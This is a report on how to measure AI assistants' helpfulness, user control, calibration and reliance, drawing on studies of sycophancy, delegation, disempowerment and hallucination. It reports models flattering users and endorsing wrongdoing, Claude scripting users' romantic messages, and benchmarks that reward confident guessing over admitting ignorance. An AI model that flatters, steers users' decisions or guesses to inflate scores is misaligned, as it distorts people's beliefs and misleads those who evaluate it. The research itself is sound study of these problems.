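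The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score was 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had raised it to 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

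This rule measures whether AI could do the whole job, which is what a client wants to know. It is a much weaker measure of how helpful an assistant is to the professional. If an architect finishes a project in half the time by correcting an AI's drawings, the AI could still score zero on that project. A rubric gives credit for partial work, but it may give too much.

Experts can also judge how easy a result is to use, which correctness tests don't measure. For *Beyond Pass@k*, 120 software developers reviewed AI-written code, and the researchers scored it for readability, style and ease of review. Across six model families, these scores correlated strongly with how often the code passed its tests (0.92), though six families are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even so, the model with the most usable code was not the one with the most correct code. In a separate trial, reviewers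 took 28% less time over code that the researchers had optimised for the new score, a direct benefit to the person using it, and they also found more of its defects.

### Whether the task goes better with the assistant

Even excellent output might not help a user who would have done just as well alone. The only way to find out whether an assistant helps is to compare people who have it with people who don't, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

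The easiest way to measure an assistant's effect is to compare people who chose to use it with people who chose not to. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, an essay on how companies assess these tools, cites a two-year study of a large IT organisation. Developers who used GitHub's Copilot assistant were more active than their colleagues, but they had been more active before it arrived. A randomised trial assigns the assistant to people or tasks by chance, so such pre-existing differences tend to even out.

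In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they had access to AI tools. They had predicted that the tools would save time, and METR would have reported the same if it had relied on their predictions.

An earlier experiment, described in the same essay, seems to contradict this. Programmers with Copilot finished a task 55% faster than those without it. But their only task was to write a small web server from scratch. Professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote, so they have to work out what a request means and avoid breaking other parts. An assistant could easily speed up the first kind of work and slow down the second.

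METR tested the tools of early 2025, and current assistants may no longer slow experienced programmers down. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixfold in the nine months to July 2026. The gap between expectation and result remains relevant because it concerns people's ability to predict a tool's effect, which better tools don't automatically improve.

Surveys taken after people start using a tool aren't much more reliable. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* gives three reasons to doubt a finding such as "87% of developers feel more productive". People work differently when they know someone is watching. New tools feel fast because they are new, but that impression typically fades within weeks. Employees also tend to give the answer they think is expected, especially if their manager chose the tool.

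A fair trial also needs a realistic comparison group. Programmers without AI still have documentation and colleagues, and an applicant without a letter assistant can reuse an old letter's structure or ask a friend to read a draft. If researchers take such help away from the comparison group, almost any assistant will look helpful.

Measured helpfulness also depends on what is counted and for how long. The essay cites an analysis of 807 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Work sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded, while the code became more complex and stayed that way. A one-month trial would have recorded only the benefit. A tool can also help its user while making more work for someone else. In another study the essay cites, AI tools raised the output of less experienced programmers, who could truthfully have rated the tools very helpful, but senior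 programmers had 6.5% more code to review and their own productivity fell by 19%.

Trials are slow, and the developer may have released a newer model by the time the results arrive. That is a good reason to use ratings and expert grades for everyday decisions, but developers need to check them against a trial occasionally.

### Why ratings favour agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or their interests. Much of the research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), and until recently it was mostly about agreement with factual claims. It is easier to detect a model wrongly agreeing that Nice is the capital of France than to judge when a model should support someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

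Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*, studied this second kind. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + answers that explicitly did not endorse)

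On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's summary gives the difference as "49% more often", which looks like a ratio, but the technology site The Decoder also reads it as percentage points. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

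In one case, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Reddit users are not neutral judges, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline. The models are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may have changed. How people rated this behaviour matters most for measuring helpfulness, and Cheng and colleagues tested that in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

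In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Chance decided whether they got a chatbot that supported their actions or one that disapproved of them. Afterwards they gave ratings on seven-point scales:

| Rating after the live conversation | Difference with the agreeing chatbot |
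|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 points |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 points |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 points |

A developer comparing the two chatbots would see higher scores for the agreeing one on quality, trust and return visits, and would probably launch it. But the people who gave it those scores had become more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. Their ratings didn't reflect this harm because they didn't experience it as harm. Many described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

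It would be hard to correct for this with the statistical adjustment for style, because the agreement itself made the difference. In one of the experiments, which varied both the tone and the content of the reply, a warm, chatty tone had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the answer or on how right they felt. People rated a reply lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it swayed them just as much.

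The experiments have two weaknesses. First, they included no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. Part of the gap in ratings could therefore come from a dislike of being criticised, and a tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might do better than one that disapproved. Second, nobody knew who had been at fault in the disputes discussed in the live conversations. Some participants may have been right, so the agreeing chatbot may have given them good advice. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, which the researchers adapted from posts where the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on people's judgement were larger in those disputes.

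PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes related experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. The title suggests that the effect of agreement extends beyond personal quarrels.

None of this proves that ratings make models sycophantic, since Cheng and colleagues didn't train any models on their participants' ratings. But if people give higher ratings to agreement and a developer trains a model on those ratings, the model is likely to agree with users more. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering.

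### When users are good judges of what helps them

One reply is that users are the best judges of an answer because they know their own goals, and a developer who overrules their ratings replaces their idea of a good answer with its own. If someone wants comfort after an argument and gets it, it seems arrogant to call the answer unhelpful because a Reddit forum would have been harsher.

People's own ratings are a good measure of comfort, because nobody can judge better than they can whether an answer made them feel understood. *The AI empathy paradox* describes research led by Joshua Wenger in which people chose between an empathetic reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic once they had read them. The rating given after reading is the better measure of comfort, because people were judging something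 they had experienced.

People want more than one thing from a chatbot, and a rating given straight after an answer mostly captures what they want in the moment. According to *Designed to Agree*, respondents in a survey about chatbots wanted more challenge and correction, but Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to agreement. Both preferences can be sincere, since someone may want honest advice in general and still enjoy hearing that they were right. A developer who wants to respect users' wishes still has to choose which preference to follow, so respecting those wishes isn't an argument for using ratings in particular.

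Users' judgement is most reliable when they can see the result for themselves soon after the answer and when the standard is their own taste or knowledge. Examples include whether a reply was clear, whether a suggestion had the right tone, and whether a short program did what they wanted. It is much less reliable in these situations:

- The user can't check the facts, as in HALIE's crosswords, where players overrated the most fluent model.
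- The benefit or cost arrives later, or falls on someone else, like the extra code that senior programmers had to review.
- The user has to estimate what would have happened without the assistant, as METR's programmers did when they predicted their own speed.
- The answer is about the user's own conduct, where being told "you were right" is pleasant whether or not it is true.

One task usually contains several of these. A person who has just finished a job letter with an assistant is an excellent judge of some aspects of it and a poor judge of others:

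| Question about the letter | How well the writer can judge | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it sound like me? | Well | Ask the writer this specific question |
| Is everything in it true? | Well, if they read it carefully | Ask the writer to confirm each claim |
| Did the assistant save me time? | Poorly | Time similar letters with and without it |
| Will it get me an interview? | Poorly | Compare callbacks between randomly chosen groups |
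| Could I now write a better letter alone? | Poorly | Have the writer produce one without help |

The wording of the question matters even when the writer is a good judge. Abdulhai and colleagues found the loss of voice in AI-assisted essays only because they asked about voice separately from satisfaction. Writers also can't vouch for claims they haven't read, which is a concern when people send AI-drafted letters as quickly as they did on Freelancer.com.

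## Measuring user control

User control covers whether the system follows the user's instructions, whether the user can see, stop and undo its actions, and whether the user keeps making the decisions that are theirs. Each needs its own measure because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. People asked Claude what to write to someone they were interested in, and it gave them complete messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one, in conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

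Claude was choosing what its users said in courtship and when they said it. They had asked it to do this, so it would score high on following instructions. They could also read each message before sending it, and change or ignore it. But they still made very few of the decisions themselves in such a personal matter.

### Following instructions

Instruction-following tests measure whether a system carries out requests. The tester asks for something with requirements that a program can check, such as a job letter of at most 250 words that doesn't mention salary. For requirements that a program can't check, such as a less formal tone, a person or another model judges the result.

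A model's score depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a request for a letter has five requirements, and the model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model scores 90% if the tester counts requirements met, but 59% if the tester counts letters that meet all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The lower figure is closer to the user's experience, since a letter that breaks one requirement still needs fixing.

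Instruction-following tests use clear, complete instructions, which users often don't give. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found that most users described their goals vaguely. In about half of the conversations, something went wrong or slowed the user down. The most common cause, in 42% of those cases, was that the user's request was unclear and the model guessed its meaning wrong. A model with a perfect score on these tests could still guess wrong, so it also needs to recognise when to ask for clarification.

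### Stepping in

An interaction trace shows how often users correct the system, undo its changes or interrupt it. These counts are cheap to collect, but each has at least two plausible readings in either direction:

| Count | A low count may mean | A high count may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The output was right, or the user didn't read it | The output was poor, or the user is careful and the system responds well |
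| Undos | The changes were good, or the user couldn't find the undo button | The changes were bad, or undoing is so easy that users experiment freely |
| Interruptions | The system stayed on track, or nobody was watching | The system often went wrong, or users could see its steps and stop it early |

One way to separate satisfaction from inattention is to compare corrections with the number of errors that needed correcting:

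correction rate = errors the user corrected / errors the user was shown

Two writers who each make two corrections look the same in a simple count. If one was shown two errors and the other ten, their correction rates are 100% and 20%. Researchers can calculate this rate when they plant the errors themselves, as Rismani and colleagues did with their job letter suggestions, but a developer looking at ordinary use can't, because they don't know how many errors there were.

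Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations that had one. The difficulty led to progress 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning, and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Users may challenge the model mainly over problems that are easy to fix, so the challenge may not have caused the progress. Even so, a developer who treated every correction as a failure and tried to reduce the count could discourage useful corrections.

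Users also accepted output unchanged less often when more was at stake, in 13% of conversations where a mistake could have serious legal, financial or public consequences, compared with 21% of those about trivial, private tasks. The real figures are probably lower, because transcripts don't include edits that people make after copying the text elsewhere.

### Feeling in control

Questionnaires ask users to rate their agreement with statements such as "I decided what the letter said", usually on a seven-point scale. Similar statements cover ownership, or whether users feel the finished work is their own. A general statement such as "I felt in control" is harder to interpret, because one person may be thinking of the stop button and another of who made the decisions.

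Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared help that people request with help that arrives on a timer. They had 66 people solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. The participants were split evenly into three groups:

- The control group had no help.
- The button group could ask the AI to take over at any time, and chose how many moves it should make.
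- The timer group decided before each puzzle how many seconds of inactivity would bring in the AI, and how many moves it would then make.

Both groups with AI help could stop the AI partway. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second, plus five cents for each move the AI made. Their bonus was based on what they had left.

The button and timer groups made similar progress and used similar amounts of help. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 in the button group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but it became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or for their progress in the puzzles. The adjustment is debatable, since the timer could have changed how often people got help. With 22 people per group, the result is suggestive at best.

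The timer group didn't report feeling less in control, even though the AI could start moving cars without being asked. Several people said they liked choosing when it would step in, and one called its help "a gentle nudge". This suggests that people can give up control over individual decisions and still feel in charge if they set the rule for when the AI acts. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group had a timer set by someone else. The evidence about control comes mainly from written comments, as Luo and colleagues did not report a separate score for it.

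People's ratings of the AI were also a poor guide to whether they used it well. Neither group with AI help made significantly more progress than the control group, and the timer group finished with significantly less money. Yet the more often people used the AI, the more competent and helpful they tended to rate it.

How much control people feel they have also depends on what they know. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month chatting with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed these goals in interviews, some people felt empowered and others felt manipulated. A questionnaire given before the interview would have recorded how much control they felt before they knew they were being steered.

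Yun and colleagues also found that control shifted from one message to the next. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings, and thought it was taking over when it changed the subject. Yun and colleagues divide control into forming a goal, acting on it, adjusting to the other side and setting limits. Asking users about each of these would be more informative than asking for a single rating, but it still wouldn't reveal errors that users don't notice. In the job letter study by Rismani and colleagues, one group accepted more faulty suggestions than the other, but both felt equally in control.

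### How much of the task the person keeps

The Human Agency Scale rates how involved a person is in a task. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced it for a survey of workers. The 2026 study of Claude conversations used the same five levels:

| Level | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task alone | The AI does everything itself |
| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
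| H3 | Equal partnership | The person and the AI do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Complete human involvement | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

The 2026 study used a random sample of conversations on the Claude website from 25 April to 9 May. The researchers, at Stanford University, defined the scale and other properties, such as how much was at stake. Anthropic then had a model read each conversation and choose a level. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic gave the researchers only totals and summaries for groups of similar conversations.

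The model rated 72% of the conversations as H4, where the human leads. Only 18.2% were H1 or H2, where the AI does most of the work, and the remaining 10% or so were H3 or H5. H1 and H2 were more common when the result was a document. They made up 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations and 53.3% of those about converting file formats, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical questions. But almost every kind of task had conversations across the whole range, so users doing similar work kept very different amounts of control.

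H4 is defined as the AI needing human input, so the 72% figure doesn't show that people made the decisions in those conversations. Someone asking about a rash has to describe it and answer questions, so the conversation could be rated H4 even if the person then did whatever Claude recommended. The messages to romantic interests could also be rated H4, because Claude couldn't write the next one until the user reported the reply.

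The accuracy of the ratings is also uncertain. For each property, the researchers labelled ten public conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the definitions until the labels always matched. They then applied the definitions to 10,000 more conversations, but only to check whether the labels varied enough to be useful. Because the ten examples had guided the rewording, agreement on them is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations.

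Finally, the sample left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for delegating longer tasks. People probably delegate more in those products, so the 72% applies to chatting with Claude and may be too high for AI use in general.

### How assistants respond when users give up control

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support or weaken a person's ability to shape their own future. It covers six behaviours. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 candidate user messages, and software picked 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. Twenty-five models then answered all the chosen messages.

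Another model, o3, started each answer at ten points and subtracted points for specific faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result without being given the explanation. An assistant that suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions scored ten, while one that explained the result directly scored zero.

| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score | How models differed |
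|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | Four of the newest scored 62% to 81%; 12 older ones scored under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% | Meta's models averaged 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% | xAI's models did best, at 50.6% |
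| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as having the assistant as a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

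Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting unusual values, a weakness that a single average would hide from developers. Scores didn't always rise as models became more capable. Newer models asked more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's became much more willing to agree to close relationships. The scores show that a new version can lose a behaviour that an older one had, but they are a poor guide to today's assistants because developers have since replaced all of these models.

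People disagree about what good behaviour looks like here. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. After correcting for chance, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The o3 judge was closer to the average opinion than most individuals were, with an agreement of 0.58. But the average opinion isn't necessarily right, particularly when people disagree this much. The researchers say developers should not use the test as a ranking or try to maximise its scores.

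Each test consists of one message and one reply. Assistants also scored low on supporting user agency in ImpactBench, which uses longer conversations, but neither test involves real users who face the consequences of a decision.

### When users approve of losing control

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with its researchers, looked for loss of control among real users. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

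- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the assistant gives the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential is the risk that the assistant's values replace the user's, for example when someone keeps asking whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential is the risk that the user acts against their own values because the assistant is making personal choices for them, as with the romantic messages.

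The study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

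Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% in software development. Health therefore looks risky by this measure, although medical conversations looked very safe on the Human Agency Scale. Both results can be right, because a person can supply all the information and still leave the judgement to Claude.

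To learn how users felt about these conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance when they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because those users didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

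This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. The users who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. They may also have liked something else about the conversations, such as their warmth. Still, the result fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship.

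Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that learns from human judgements and scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting for high scores had little effect on the share of disempowering answers. Training on those scores would probably not make the problem much worse, but developers couldn't rely on it to fix it.

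### The case for delegating

People often want to hand over decisions, and a metric that always rewards more control would give them a lower score for doing so. Someone who asks an assistant to format a document doesn't want to approve every margin. Even for a personal message, someone writing in a second language may have good reasons to ask the assistant to write the whole thing.

Workers in the 2025 survey were fairly open to delegation. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 people in the United States about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on average wanted AI to take over, even after considering possible job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. The researchers state that a higher level on the Human Agency Scale isn't better in itself.

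Sharma and colleagues agree that relying on someone else's judgement isn't necessarily harmful. They point out that losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower a person who has satellite navigation. By contrast, HumanAgencyBench deducts points when an assistant makes a major decision that the user has explicitly asked it to make. That seems sensible when a user asks hastily about quitting a job, but less so when they have thought about it for months and want a clear recommendation.

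The objection is sound against any metric that only counts how much the user does, but it isn't a reason for developers to assume that people want to delegate. For 47.5% of tasks in the same survey, workers wanted more involvement than AI experts considered necessary. Workers rated automation positively for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media, and several in those fields said they wanted help with tedious work but not with creating content. Developers have to ask people which work they want to keep, because the answer varies by person and task.

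Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a reasonable starting point in *Combodied Agents*. They argue that people can delegate almost everything in routine, low-risk tasks that are easy to reverse, but that health, learning and high-stakes decisions may call for more explanation and consent. In every case, the person should still be able to choose, refuse, correct and recover.

### A metric that respects delegation

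A better metric would compare the control people have with the control they want. Before a task, users could mark which decisions they want to keep and which they are happy to hand over. A developer could then calculate two rates:

overreach = kept decisions that the assistant made / all kept decisions

needless asking = delegated decisions that the assistant sent back / all delegated decisions

Suppose an applicant writing a job letter wants to make four decisions personally, including which past job to emphasise and whether to mention a career break, and leaves ten others about wording and layout to the assistant. If the assistant makes those two decisions without asking, its overreach is two out of four, or 50%. If it also asks which font to use, its needless asking is one out of ten, or 10%.

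The developer would need to report the rates of both overreach and needless asking, because an assistant could avoid all overreach by asking about everything, or all needless asking by never asking. If a user delegated the whole letter, they would have kept no decisions for themselves, so the assistant would not be penalized for doing as they wished.

The main difficulty is that people can't foresee every decision, and may change their minds once they see what they have delegated. The interface could show them which decisions the assistant made and let them take any of them back at any point. The developer could also ask a sample of users a week later whether they would delegate the same decisions again. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages had wanted them at the time, so asking only at the start would have missed their regret.

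## Measuring calibration and appropriate reliance

A user who makes the final decision still has to judge how far to trust the assistant's contribution. Someone checking a job letter the assistant drafted may not want to verify every date and job title, and would like the assistant to point out the doubtful ones. Calibration metrics compare an assistant's confidence with its accuracy. Reliance metrics measure how often people accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers need both, because people can misread the confidence of even a well-calibrated assistant.

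### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers collect statements that each come with a confidence, group those with similar confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its statements that are true. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all statements × |average confidence − share true|)

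Suppose an assistant makes ten statements about an applicant's career, each with 90% confidence, and six are true. All ten fall in the same confidence group, so the calibration error is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30. If the assistant had given 60% confidence each time, the error would be 0.

The Brier score looks at each statement separately. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better:

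Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

At 90% confidence, each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. At 60% confidence, it is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 0.30 gap, so it comes entirely from better calibration. The other 0.24 remains because the assistant gives true and false statements the same confidence. An assistant that says "60%" about everything can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a writer decide which four statements to check.

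Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The table adds a more informative assistant to the example and counts ties as half:

| Confidence in ten statements, six of them true | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
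|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four true), 40% for five (two true) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A writer who checked only the five statements the last assistant rated at 40% would find three of the four errors. The Brier score improves because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, so Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of how predictable a system is.

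A model can have a low calibration error and still give users many falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if every answer is wrong and the worst possible if every answer is right. They add that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than labelling it as doubtful, since some users ignore the label.

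These metrics also need answers that are right or wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which may say 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. No single 7 is wrong, so checking answers individually would not show that the answers as a whole are far from random.

### What readers infer from the wording

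Most assistant answers don't include a confidence figure, so users have to guess from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can read these probabilities even when the user can't. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probabilities of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. They also had 122 people read the questions and the models' explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

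The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. They were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

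In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Readers sensibly trusted explanations that said "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. But they also trusted longer explanations more, without getting any better at spotting errors. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. Head-to-head voters also tend to favour long answers, so a developer who lengthened explanations could gain both votes and trust without helping users notice mistakes.

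Steyvers and colleagues then used existing ratings to simulate an assistant whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as those for a low-confidence answer that began "I am not sure". Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in the simulation, but nobody used an assistant that worked this way throughout.

The size of the original gap may not apply to ordinary use either. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who expected a normal level of accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but a fluent explanation could still make the remaining ones hard to notice.

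### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are four possible cases:

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

A study needs to know which advice was right and what each person did with it. It can then calculate two rates:

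over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 200 people also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, the model had been right in 39% of cases and they were right in 33%. The models were right about half the time overall, so these figures imply roughly the following split:

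| | Same answer as the model | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 42% | 7% |
| The model was wrong | 40% | 11% |

The over-reliance rate is 40 / 51, or about 78%, and the under-reliance rate is 7 / 49, or about 14%. People followed the model almost as often when it was wrong (78%) as when it was right (86%), which can't be inferred from the 82% agreement rate alone.

It would be unfair to call these people careless, because most of them didn't know the subjects and they would have scored slightly higher by copying the model every time. When the wording matched the model's confidence, they got better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. Being told that an answer is probably wrong doesn't help much if you have no way to find the right one. A warning beside a doubtful date should be more useful to a job applicant, who knows where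 they worked and when.

Some people who agree with an AI's advice may have reached the same answer without it, so agreement doesn't always mean reliance. A stricter study would have people answer first, then show them the advice and count how many change their answer. This takes longer, and people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer.

Under-reliance is especially hard to measure in writing tasks, because a writer who rejects a correct sentence may simply prefer their own. Factual claims are easier, because a researcher can check whether the writer deleted something true. A writer who keeps a planted mistake, as some did in the job letter study by Rismani and colleagues, is clearly over-relying on the AI.

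### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An assistant can also say "I don't know", which spares the user from judging a doubtful answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests discourage this response, which is partly why models give it too rarely. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature*.

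Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the expected scores are:

guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

declining = 0

If a benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that has no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so it scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might rate that response below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

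The 2026 paper has an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini. The original lead of o4-mini therefore came from more frequent guessing rather than greater knowledge.

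Tests can remove this incentive by deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula. The 2026 version uses 3.) Suppose t is 0.75 and a model is 60% sure of an answer. Its expected score if it answers is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

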